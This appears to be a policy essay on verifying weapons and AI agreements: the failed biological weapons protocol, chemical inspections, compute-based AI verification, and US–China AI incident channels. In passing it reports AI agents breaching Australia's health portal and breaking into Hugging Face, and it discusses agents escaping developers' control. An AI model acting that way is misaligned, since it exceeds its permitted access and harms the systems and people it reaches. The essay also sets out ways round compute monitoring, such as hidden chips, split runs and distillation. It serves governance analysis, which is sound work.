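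VEREX assessed 21 measures. Some could be carried out remotely, such as monitoring scientific publications or satellite images. Others required access to a site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records or taking samples. The experts reported in 1993 that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that combining them could make compliance clearer. For example, a state might declare that a factory made animal vaccine, while the factory's records showed that it bought far more nutrient for growing bacteria than the vaccine required.

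Inspectors in Iraq soon used that method. UN officials found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995, under pressure over this gap, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. It revealed much more the next month after a senior official defected. These inspectors had the Security Council's authority over a defeated country, which is much more power than most states would ever give a permanent inspectorate. But the case suggests that biological weapons work can leave evidence for inspectors to find.

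A special conference in 1994 set up the BWC Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to turn the experts' study into a legal text. In 1997 the delegations were still far from agreement. A negotiating paper the group circulated that year had square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around the 60-day deadline for a state's first declaration, the organisation that would receive it, and the word "verification" in the protocol's name.

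In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have made short visits to some of the declared sites, chosen at random, but the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. A state that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation at any site, but an investigation of a facility would have needed majority approval from the organisation's executive council.

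### Why the United States refused

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government would not support the text and that further amendments could not save it. He argued that a cheating state could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted in Wasil et al.), and that visits could expose American companies' secrets and weaknesses in American defences against biological attack. He also feared that the protocol would weaken the Australia Group's export controls. Several developing countries wanted to use the negotiations to end those controls.

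Supporters replied that the protocol was never meant to provide certainty. Declarations would give investigators a baseline, and anyone hiding work at an undeclared site would have to keep it secret from staff, suppliers and foreign intelligence agencies. If the state should have declared the site, its discovery would be evidence of a breach. Supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had weakened the provisions for visits during the talks to protect industry and biodefence, and they found it odd that the United States then rejected the protocol as too weak.

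Six weeks later the *New York Times* reported on several secret American biodefence projects. In one, a team bought equipment on the open market and built a small germ factory to see whether anyone would notice. The experiment supported the American claim that such a plant would be hard to detect. But the government had not listed the projects in its annual reports under the convention, and critics suspected that it mainly wanted to keep them hidden.

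The American objections were strongest against the random visits, which were unlikely to catch a careful cheat and exposed honest companies to some risk. They were weaker against investigations of specific suspicions, because these would have let a state with good intelligence about a secret laboratory send in a neutral team without the Security Council. The existing convention provided no way to do that.

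### One problem in two venues

Russia and the United States ended these efforts for different immediate reasons. Russia refused to open military sites that probably contained evidence of its violations. The United States wanted to protect its legal biodefence work and large drug industry, and it doubted that inspections in other countries would reveal enough to justify opening its own facilities. Both faced the conflict between transparency and security that also limits nuclear inspections. The conflict is more severe in biology because an inspector has to learn a great deal about a laboratory to tell what its work is for.

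A single refusal did more damage when more states were party to the talks. Russia could close its own sites, but it could not stop Britain and the United States from opening theirs to each other. In Geneva, the United States' refusal ended the plan for everyone. According to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) from CBW Events, a newsletter that follows the convention's meetings, several delegations wanted the Ad Hoc Group to continue without American support, but the group worked by consensus and had to stop. In December 2001 the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate. The other parties did not agree, so the mandate still formally exists.

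A vote might have saved the protocol, as one saved the Arms Trade Treaty twelve years later. But without the United States, inspectors would have had no access to the world's largest biotechnology industry, and it isn't clear how many other states would have joined. China, Iran and Pakistan also objected to the text, but because of the American refusal they never had to say whether they would accept it.

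### What chemical inspectors can do

Governments did create an inspectorate for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose, but it adds lists of specific chemicals whose quantities inspectors can check. A militarily useful stockpile runs to many tonnes, and chemicals, unlike pathogens, do not reproduce. Several states also had large declared stockpiles to destroy. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of agent, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last declared stocks.

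The table compares the two attempts in biology with the chemical system.

| | Three-state process, 1992 | Draft biological protocol, 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | Civilian sites, on request | Declared sites, chosen at random | Declared military and industrial sites |
| A suspected secret site | No agreed access if it was military | Investigation if a majority of the council approved | Inspection unless three-quarters of the council objected |
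| Outcome | Lapsed in the mid-1990s | Rejected by the United States | In force since 1997 |

Under the chemical treaty, a state can demand an inspection of any suspected site in another member state. Wasil and colleagues explain that the inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice, that the accused state cannot refuse them, and that the executive council has 12 hours to stop them. No state has ever demanded such an inspection. Governments may fear a demand in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The right to demand inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in.

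Russia is now the hardest case. In October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accused Russia of killing with the nerve agent Novichok in Britain and of systematically using toxic chemicals against Ukraine. Russia denies such charges. It lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 election. The biological convention could not impose that penalty because it has no council.

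Syria shows how a permanent inspection body can resume its work after a change of government. OPCW inspectors spent years documenting the Assad government's false declarations but could not force it to correct them. After Assad fell, the new government let them back in. According to the British statement, Syria has regained its rights as a member, and 42 leftover chemical munitions were destroyed in August 2026. The OPCW still had the staff and records to take up the work, whereas the American and British visits to Russian laboratories created no permanent institution.

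### Another working group

The biological convention's permanent staff is a support unit of four people. In December 2022 the parties agreed by consensus to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate, which covers compliance and verification and mentions "possible legally-binding measures", put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025.

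Even if the parties adopted the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), progress would be modest. On verification, the chairman's draft recommends a further working group, which would meet for perhaps 20 days a year to consider inspections, compulsory declarations and a possible new organisation. The group would report by consensus to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft would also increase the support unit from four people to seven and create permanent bodies for scientific advice and for help to poorer countries.

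The working group met in December 2025 but got only to page 21 of a 29-page draft report and failed to adopt it. The parties' annual meeting, planned for three days, then lasted only one because Russia blocked the agenda. Russia has prevented a full annual meeting since 2022 by objecting to the rules on how observers take part. By comparison, TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* describes the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026 as a five-day session with a budget to consider and 21 council seats to fill.

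The group met again in February and August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly supported the draft and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Some delegates also refused in the full meeting to approve passages they had accepted in informal talks, and the visibly frustrated chairman ended the first day's meeting early.

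By the end of August the delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. But no passage counts unless the parties accept the whole report, so the group may be further from success than it looks. The open questions included whether the new bodies must also work by consensus and what the text should say about export restrictions.

The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, followed by the annual meeting of the parties on 14–16 December. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, still expected agreement in December but warned that without it "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to discuss moving the work to another forum. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological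 weapons. Moving the work there might help with investigating attacks, but the protocol would not cover a secret programme like Biopreparat.

### An AI system that everyone can trust

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a surprise because American officials had avoided the subject of verification for more than two decades. According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged other governments to treat the speech as a political opening, even though AI could not solve the verification problem by itself.

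There was little follow-up to the plan. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, notes that the US government published no paper explaining it. At an event in Geneva in December 2025, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states complete their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it to AI.

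AI could plausibly help with some of the 21 measures that VEREX studied, especially comparing publications, trade records and declarations, but inspectors would have to follow up the results. If five of 10,000 laboratories were doing secret weapons work, a system that flagged four of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would list about 104 suspects, 100 of them innocent. Inspectors could visit them all and probably find some of the guilty. Without inspectors, governments would have only the list of suspects. Russia and the United States would also each be unlikely to accept results from the other's model if they could not examine how it worked.

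### A pandemic agreement without the United States

Governments have also been negotiating over natural outbreaks. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States, the largest funder of global health, to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and American officials stopped taking part in talks on a pandemic treaty. The other members still agreed on the main text of the treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. They approved it in committee in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and adopted it the next day.

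WHO member states postponed the hardest part, an annex that is supposed to govern the sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, along with the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*).

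Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries fear that they would then have no way to identify the companies that owe them vaccines in return for the data. By November, nine rounds of talks had failed to produce an agreement, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* ("WHO reports progress in negotiations on pandemic agreement"). Three more rounds are due early in 2027, with a new deadline in May.

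The countries still negotiating disagree about who should benefit, so American opposition does not explain the whole deadlock. But the United States can affect the outcome from outside the talks. It has been negotiating health aid agreements with individual African governments and seeking quick access to pathogen samples in return. If it can get samples this way, American companies will have less need of the WHO system, and the countries that supply the samples will have less to bargain with in Geneva.

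## Whether two states or many could verify limits on AI

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles, but governments have never set up lasting inspections of biological laboratories. AI resembles both cases, because developers train frontier models on many thousands of expensive chips, in buildings that draw as much power as a town, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Whether inspectors could verify an agreement therefore depends largely on whether it limits chips or models.

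### Telling uses apart, and keeping secrets

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies on two dimensions, one of which is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship is easy to recognise because it has heavy armour and large guns that no merchant ship needs. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating.

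Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When integration is high, close inspection reveals much more than compliance, including other weapons and commercial secrets. A technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" when it is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They put modern biotechnology there, along with drones and cyber weapons.

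| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Range of uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Narrow | Limits that satellites could check, with inspections added later |
| Nuclear material | Only with inspections | Narrow | Intrusive inspections that most states accept |
| Modern biotechnology | Rarely | Very wide | A ban without inspectors |
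| AI (forecast) | Rarely | Very wide | No agreement expected on military AI |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept the risk of letting them in.

Technologies can also move between these categories. In 1964 Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Coe had earlier credited better satellites for the 1972 agreements. Vaynman and Volpe add that the rockets had become easier to tell apart from the missiles.

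Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied, but they expect it to fall into the dead zone because the signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code, which governments won't want rivals to read. They suggest making rules about what states do with AI instead of what they may possess, but accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

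This forecast is about military AI, but many proposed rules for frontier AI treat military and civilian models alike. If developers must declare every training run above a certain size, an inspector needs to know the size of the run but not the purpose of the model, which avoids much of the difficulty of distinguishing military from civilian uses. Secrecy would still be a problem, because inspectors would need access to an industry that serves banks, hospitals and armies.

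### What inspectors would look for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared uses of compute are accurate and follow the rules. They must also check for undeclared uses, which could be secret projects in known data centres or entire hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check, so careful monitoring of declared training runs achieves little if nobody is looking for hidden chips.

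The table applies this to five things an agreement might cover.

| What to check | Evidence | Possible inspector | Secret at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip stocks | Production and sales records, serial numbers, spot checks | Chip-making states, a rival state or an international body | Customers and size of stocks | Company records exist; a worldwide registry is a proposal |
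| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits, power use, visits | National intelligence agencies from outside; agreed inspectors inside | Locations and layouts | Works for large sites |
| Training runs | Computer logs, power and network measurements, repeats of random segments | A technical team with a jointly guarded computer cluster | Model weights (the trained parameters), algorithms and data | Mostly proposals |
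| Pre-release tests | Test results that inspectors can reproduce on the same model | A national AI institute or jointly approved testers | Model weights and dangerous test questions | Small pilots |
| Incident reports | Company logs, staff accounts, victims' records | National regulators, who then compare reports | Security flaws and intelligence methods | Little developed |

States have accepted some of these risks before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that nearly all states disclose their nuclear energy sites. A list of data centres seems no more sensitive than these disclosures, although it would help a government plan the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

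Pre-release tests have a different weakness, which is that inspectors might confirm the score a developer reported for its model and still not know whether the model was safe. Missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it occurs.

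Incident reports are probably the hardest to verify, because an incident may leave traces only in the company's own logs. The best independent evidence would often come from the victim, who may be in another country, as when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's health portal. Members of an agreement that included such countries could compare their accounts with the developer's. Under an agreement between only the United States and China, each government would have to rely on the other's companies to report their own accidents.

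### Which methods already exist

Governments that regulate AI by compute mostly rely on figures the companies report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that the United States required reports above its own threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither had an independent technical way to check the figures.

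Ansari rates 20 verification mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, are available now. So are power meters, although power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Software for recognising AI training has been 95 per cent accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

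The verification methods that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Engineers have proposed putting a meter in each chip to count its operations, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point in mid-2032 at the earliest. Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies for that long.

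Some chips already offer Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. In a pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute used a version of it to test AI models confidentially. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high-level security certificate. Fixing such flaws can mean replacing chips already in use, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also each have reason to distrust chips the other had designed.

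Separate devices attached to the chips would avoid some of these problems. A network tap could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could repeat random segments of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides guard, to check whether they get roughly the same result. The developer would control what information left the cluster.

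These devices are still mostly proposals. The most thorough taps would require new hardware next to the chips, and a sensor for every chip would mean installing millions of sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust, but it does not address how to find undeclared chips.

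Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies could help states verify limits on AI without new hardware. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small team and watching it closely. The number of witnesses may also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

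The nuclear record suggests that governments should not wait for a complete AI verification system. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced weaker ones. International inspectors checked research reactors before whole national programmes, and the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends that AI verification start with a limited system that has the legal powers to expand. That system could include billing records, staff interviews and visits to declared data centres.

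### A declaration rule between two states

Suppose an agreement requires each state to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Each declaration gives the run's location, dates, number of chips, total operations and safety test results. The amount of computation used in training is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule.

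*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly enough power for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a site too small for satellites to find reliably would need at least about 290 days to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold were 10²⁵, a site just under the detection limit would reach it in about 29 days.

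Washington and Beijing could use satellites, spies and public records such as building permits to look for large undeclared sites. Washington can estimate how many chips China has bought legally from American companies, but it would know less about the chips that China makes itself or obtains through smugglers.

In declared data centres, the main task would be to check that declared work accounts for all the computation. If a tenth of a 100,000-chip cluster's capacity were unaccounted for, the cluster could carry out the same secret run as a hidden site with 10,000 chips. Power measurements would need a margin of error well below 10 per cent to rule this out.

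Two governments could design the measuring devices together and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. US companies would have to open many more sites than the other country's, though, because the United States has much more compute. The two governments would also have to decide whether to include military data centres. Either government could hide computing in these centres if they were exempt, but including them would let inspectors into some of the sites each government most wants to protect.

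### The same rule with more states

Neither government could keep track of the world's chips alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Someone could build a secret cluster of 10,000 chips with 0.3 per cent of those 3.4 million.

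A few suppliers have records that could reduce this uncertainty. They include TSMC, ASML and the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Taiwan and South Korea would have to share production records and let inspectors follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for new chips, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. Inspectors would still have to find the chips that companies had already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether these measures are technically possible, not whether governments would accept them.

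States that host data centres for foreign customers would have to make cloud companies identify those customers and report how much compute each one used, because an American or Chinese developer could otherwise avoid inspectors at home by renting chips abroad. Baker and colleagues think that a host can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, and that its failure to report one could be a sign of complicity.

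An international inspectorate could add these reports together. If a developer split a training run among three countries and used 4 × 10²⁵ operations in each, no host would see a run above the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed it. The United States and China could do the same only if every host gave them its customer records. An inspectorate could also keep working in other countries if those two stopped cooperating, as the IAEA did after North Korea expelled its inspectors.

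The inspectorate would also bring more people close to valuable secrets. Stolen model weights would be much more useful to a rival than a list of data centres, and a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place. But the inspectorate would not need to hold the weights. It could keep the records of chips and sites, while tests ran on a guarded cluster that released only a pass or a fail. Governments would still worry that its staff might pass on the locations of sites, especially after the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq.

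Like the IAEA, the inspectorate would probably depend on tips from the intelligence agencies of powerful states. Baker and colleagues point out that authorising an international body to spy would create new risks for states. They suggest that smaller countries could trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States. This would work only while the two powers wanted to expose each other. If both broke the rule and agreed to say nothing, other countries would need evidence of their own.

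### Better algorithms and published models

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's researchers assumed, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. Its developer would no longer have to declare it, and about 370 chips could train it in 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as training requires fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of verification. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should remain possible for longer.

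Developers can also get around a training threshold without inventing better algorithms. Ansari mentions distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further. Anyone who starts with a strong open-weight model can skip most of the expensive training and stay far below the threshold.

In 2023, Baker recommended revising the threshold, but there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for the leading models doubles about every six months, which would make it 64 times larger in three years. If the threshold rises at the same pace, inspectors have a manageable number of training runs to check, but models once considered dangerous are no longer covered. If it is lowered to keep covering a given danger, inspectors eventually have to monitor small companies and universities.

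Baker and colleagues would focus verification on the newest systems. They think no agreement could keep a capability rare indefinitely, so verification should let governments see it early and prepare defences before it spreads. If tests showed that a new model was much better at finding software flaws, for example, companies could use it to repair important systems before criminals had anything similar.

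A declaration and a set of tests before publication matter more for open-weight models, because they might be the last chance to add safeguards or persuade the developer to wait. These models have caught up so quickly that governments might have only a few months to prepare. That could be enough time to fix software, but vaccines and better laboratory security would probably take longer.

Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly. Limits on experiments would be harder to check because experiments can be much smaller than a frontier training run. Researchers have begun to study this problem, for example in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

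The threshold would need frequent revision, which is a reason to let a small group set it, even if many states help to verify it. Washington and Beijing could change it as soon as they agreed, although either could refuse. A larger agreement would need a binding majority vote like the one in the Montreal Protocol.

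## What US–China channels have delivered

The United States and China have started work on a direct line for warning each other when an AI system does something dangerous. This is easier than setting up AI inspections, which remain mostly proposals. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow found that a similar line was much more useful once they had agreed when to use it and what to do after a message arrived.

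### How Washington and Moscow handled accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The US and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline the following June. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, because written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before answering.

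Leaders first used the US–Soviet hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, US carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders might have taken this for an American attack on Egypt, so President Johnson wrote to Premier Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed that government's leader.

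The hotline agreement did not specify what the two governments had to tell each other, but a separate 1971 agreement did so for nuclear accidents. If a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorisation, its owner had to notify the other state immediately and try to make the weapon harmless. Either state could also ask the other about an unexplained incident.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more common danger. American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and in May 1967 Soviet destroyers collided with the USS Walker on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. A captain could follow these rules without calling his capital. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints. But the rules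 could not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

The nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, mainly handle routine notices, such as a day's warning of a long-range missile test. Staff who exchange messages regularly are more likely to notice a broken link or a strange message than staff who wait years for a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking about AI before an emergency.

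### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island with its crew of 24. For many hours, senior Chinese officials did not take calls from American officials, including the ambassador in Beijing. China held the crew for eleven days.

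The two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

One common explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak for the leadership until it has settled on a position. Another is that Beijing does not want to make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near its coast. The second explanation applies less to AI accidents, which could start in either country and do not depend on military operations near China. But the first would apply fully, and an AI agent could do a lot of damage while officials waited for instructions.

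The two militaries have done better with regular meetings about conduct at sea and in the air. They signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998 but did not agree on detailed rules for encounters until 2014, thirteen years after the Hainan collision. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* notes that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since. Godek and Elmgren cite the meetings as a model for AI talks because of their regular schedule and narrow scope, but these features did not prevent the suspension during the 2022 crisis over Taiwan.

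The latest military maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the officers reviewed how the two sides had followed the encounter rules that year and chose topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Unlike these military talks, the AI talks do not yet have written rules to review or a schedule for the next year.

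### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology policy officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation included officials from technology agencies, but its leader, Yang Tao, managed relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

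The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for a larger role for the United Nations. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. No second round followed before Biden left office.

The two presidents issued a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva meeting. It had taken more than a year to negotiate. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a military could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might have little other information. It also provides no way to check compliance. Still, both governments published the commitment,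 so each can cite it to the other.

### The talks move to the trade negotiators

Official talks resumed under President Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to launch new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That prospect may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

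The first session took place in the United States in September, shortly before the Washington summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round. The Geneva meeting had been part of a separate process. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the week's exchanges as candid and constructive, as official accounts usually do.

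This arrangement fixed one of the problems in Geneva, because Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the session, have similar jobs, speak for their presidents and already meet regularly. But they are economic officials whose other business is tariffs and export controls. This makes it easy to trade concessions across issues, which appeals to Brundage and Werner. Sheehan, Knight and Singer would prefer to keep safety work separate from chip sales, which the arrangement makes hard.

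### Two texts from one summit

Xi and Trump met in Washington in the last week of September, and the two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

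| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
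| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for superintelligent systems, so the difference in names matters less than it seems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to use the new term, though the Chinese text kept the old one. If the two governments later write a threshold for alerts, they will have to make sure the American term covers accidents caused by ordinary AI agents.

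The missing definition of an incident is more serious. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either government should do after an alert. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement covered which incidents to report and how to respond in a few paragraphs. An AI version could require a government to name the system involved, list the networks it had reached, and confirm whether anyone had stopped it. It could also let a government that found an unknown agent in its networks ask whether the other country's developers had lost control of one.

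Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for an alert. Triolo thought an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country might trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought both leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

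Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts than Chan's and would require Washington to tell Beijing about incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, in which American agents broke into an American company. A government would probably resist reporting such an embarrassing incident to a rival that had not been harmed by it. Chan's threshold is easier to accept, but an alert might come only after a hospital had closed, when an earlier warning could have prevented the closure.

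Both governments spoke well of the new dialogue. China's description of it appears in the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, who rejects global rules on AI, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Chinese summary of the September agreement does not mention pre-release testing, so testing was an American plan for the agenda and not yet a shared one.

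### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they and President Putin issued their nuclear declaration. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. According to the Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

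These are different rules. Warships carry automatic guns that can fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could decide to. If such a gun counted as AI, the first rule would forbid its automatic mode, while the second would probably allow it. The second could also allow more worrying systems, such as a drone that chose its own targets in a battle that a human commander had started.

Trump's account was less specific. He reportedly said he and Xi "didn't get into definitions", which would mean they had not settled what counts as a major action. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also cites a Fox News report in which Trump said, without giving details, that both leaders wanted regulations.

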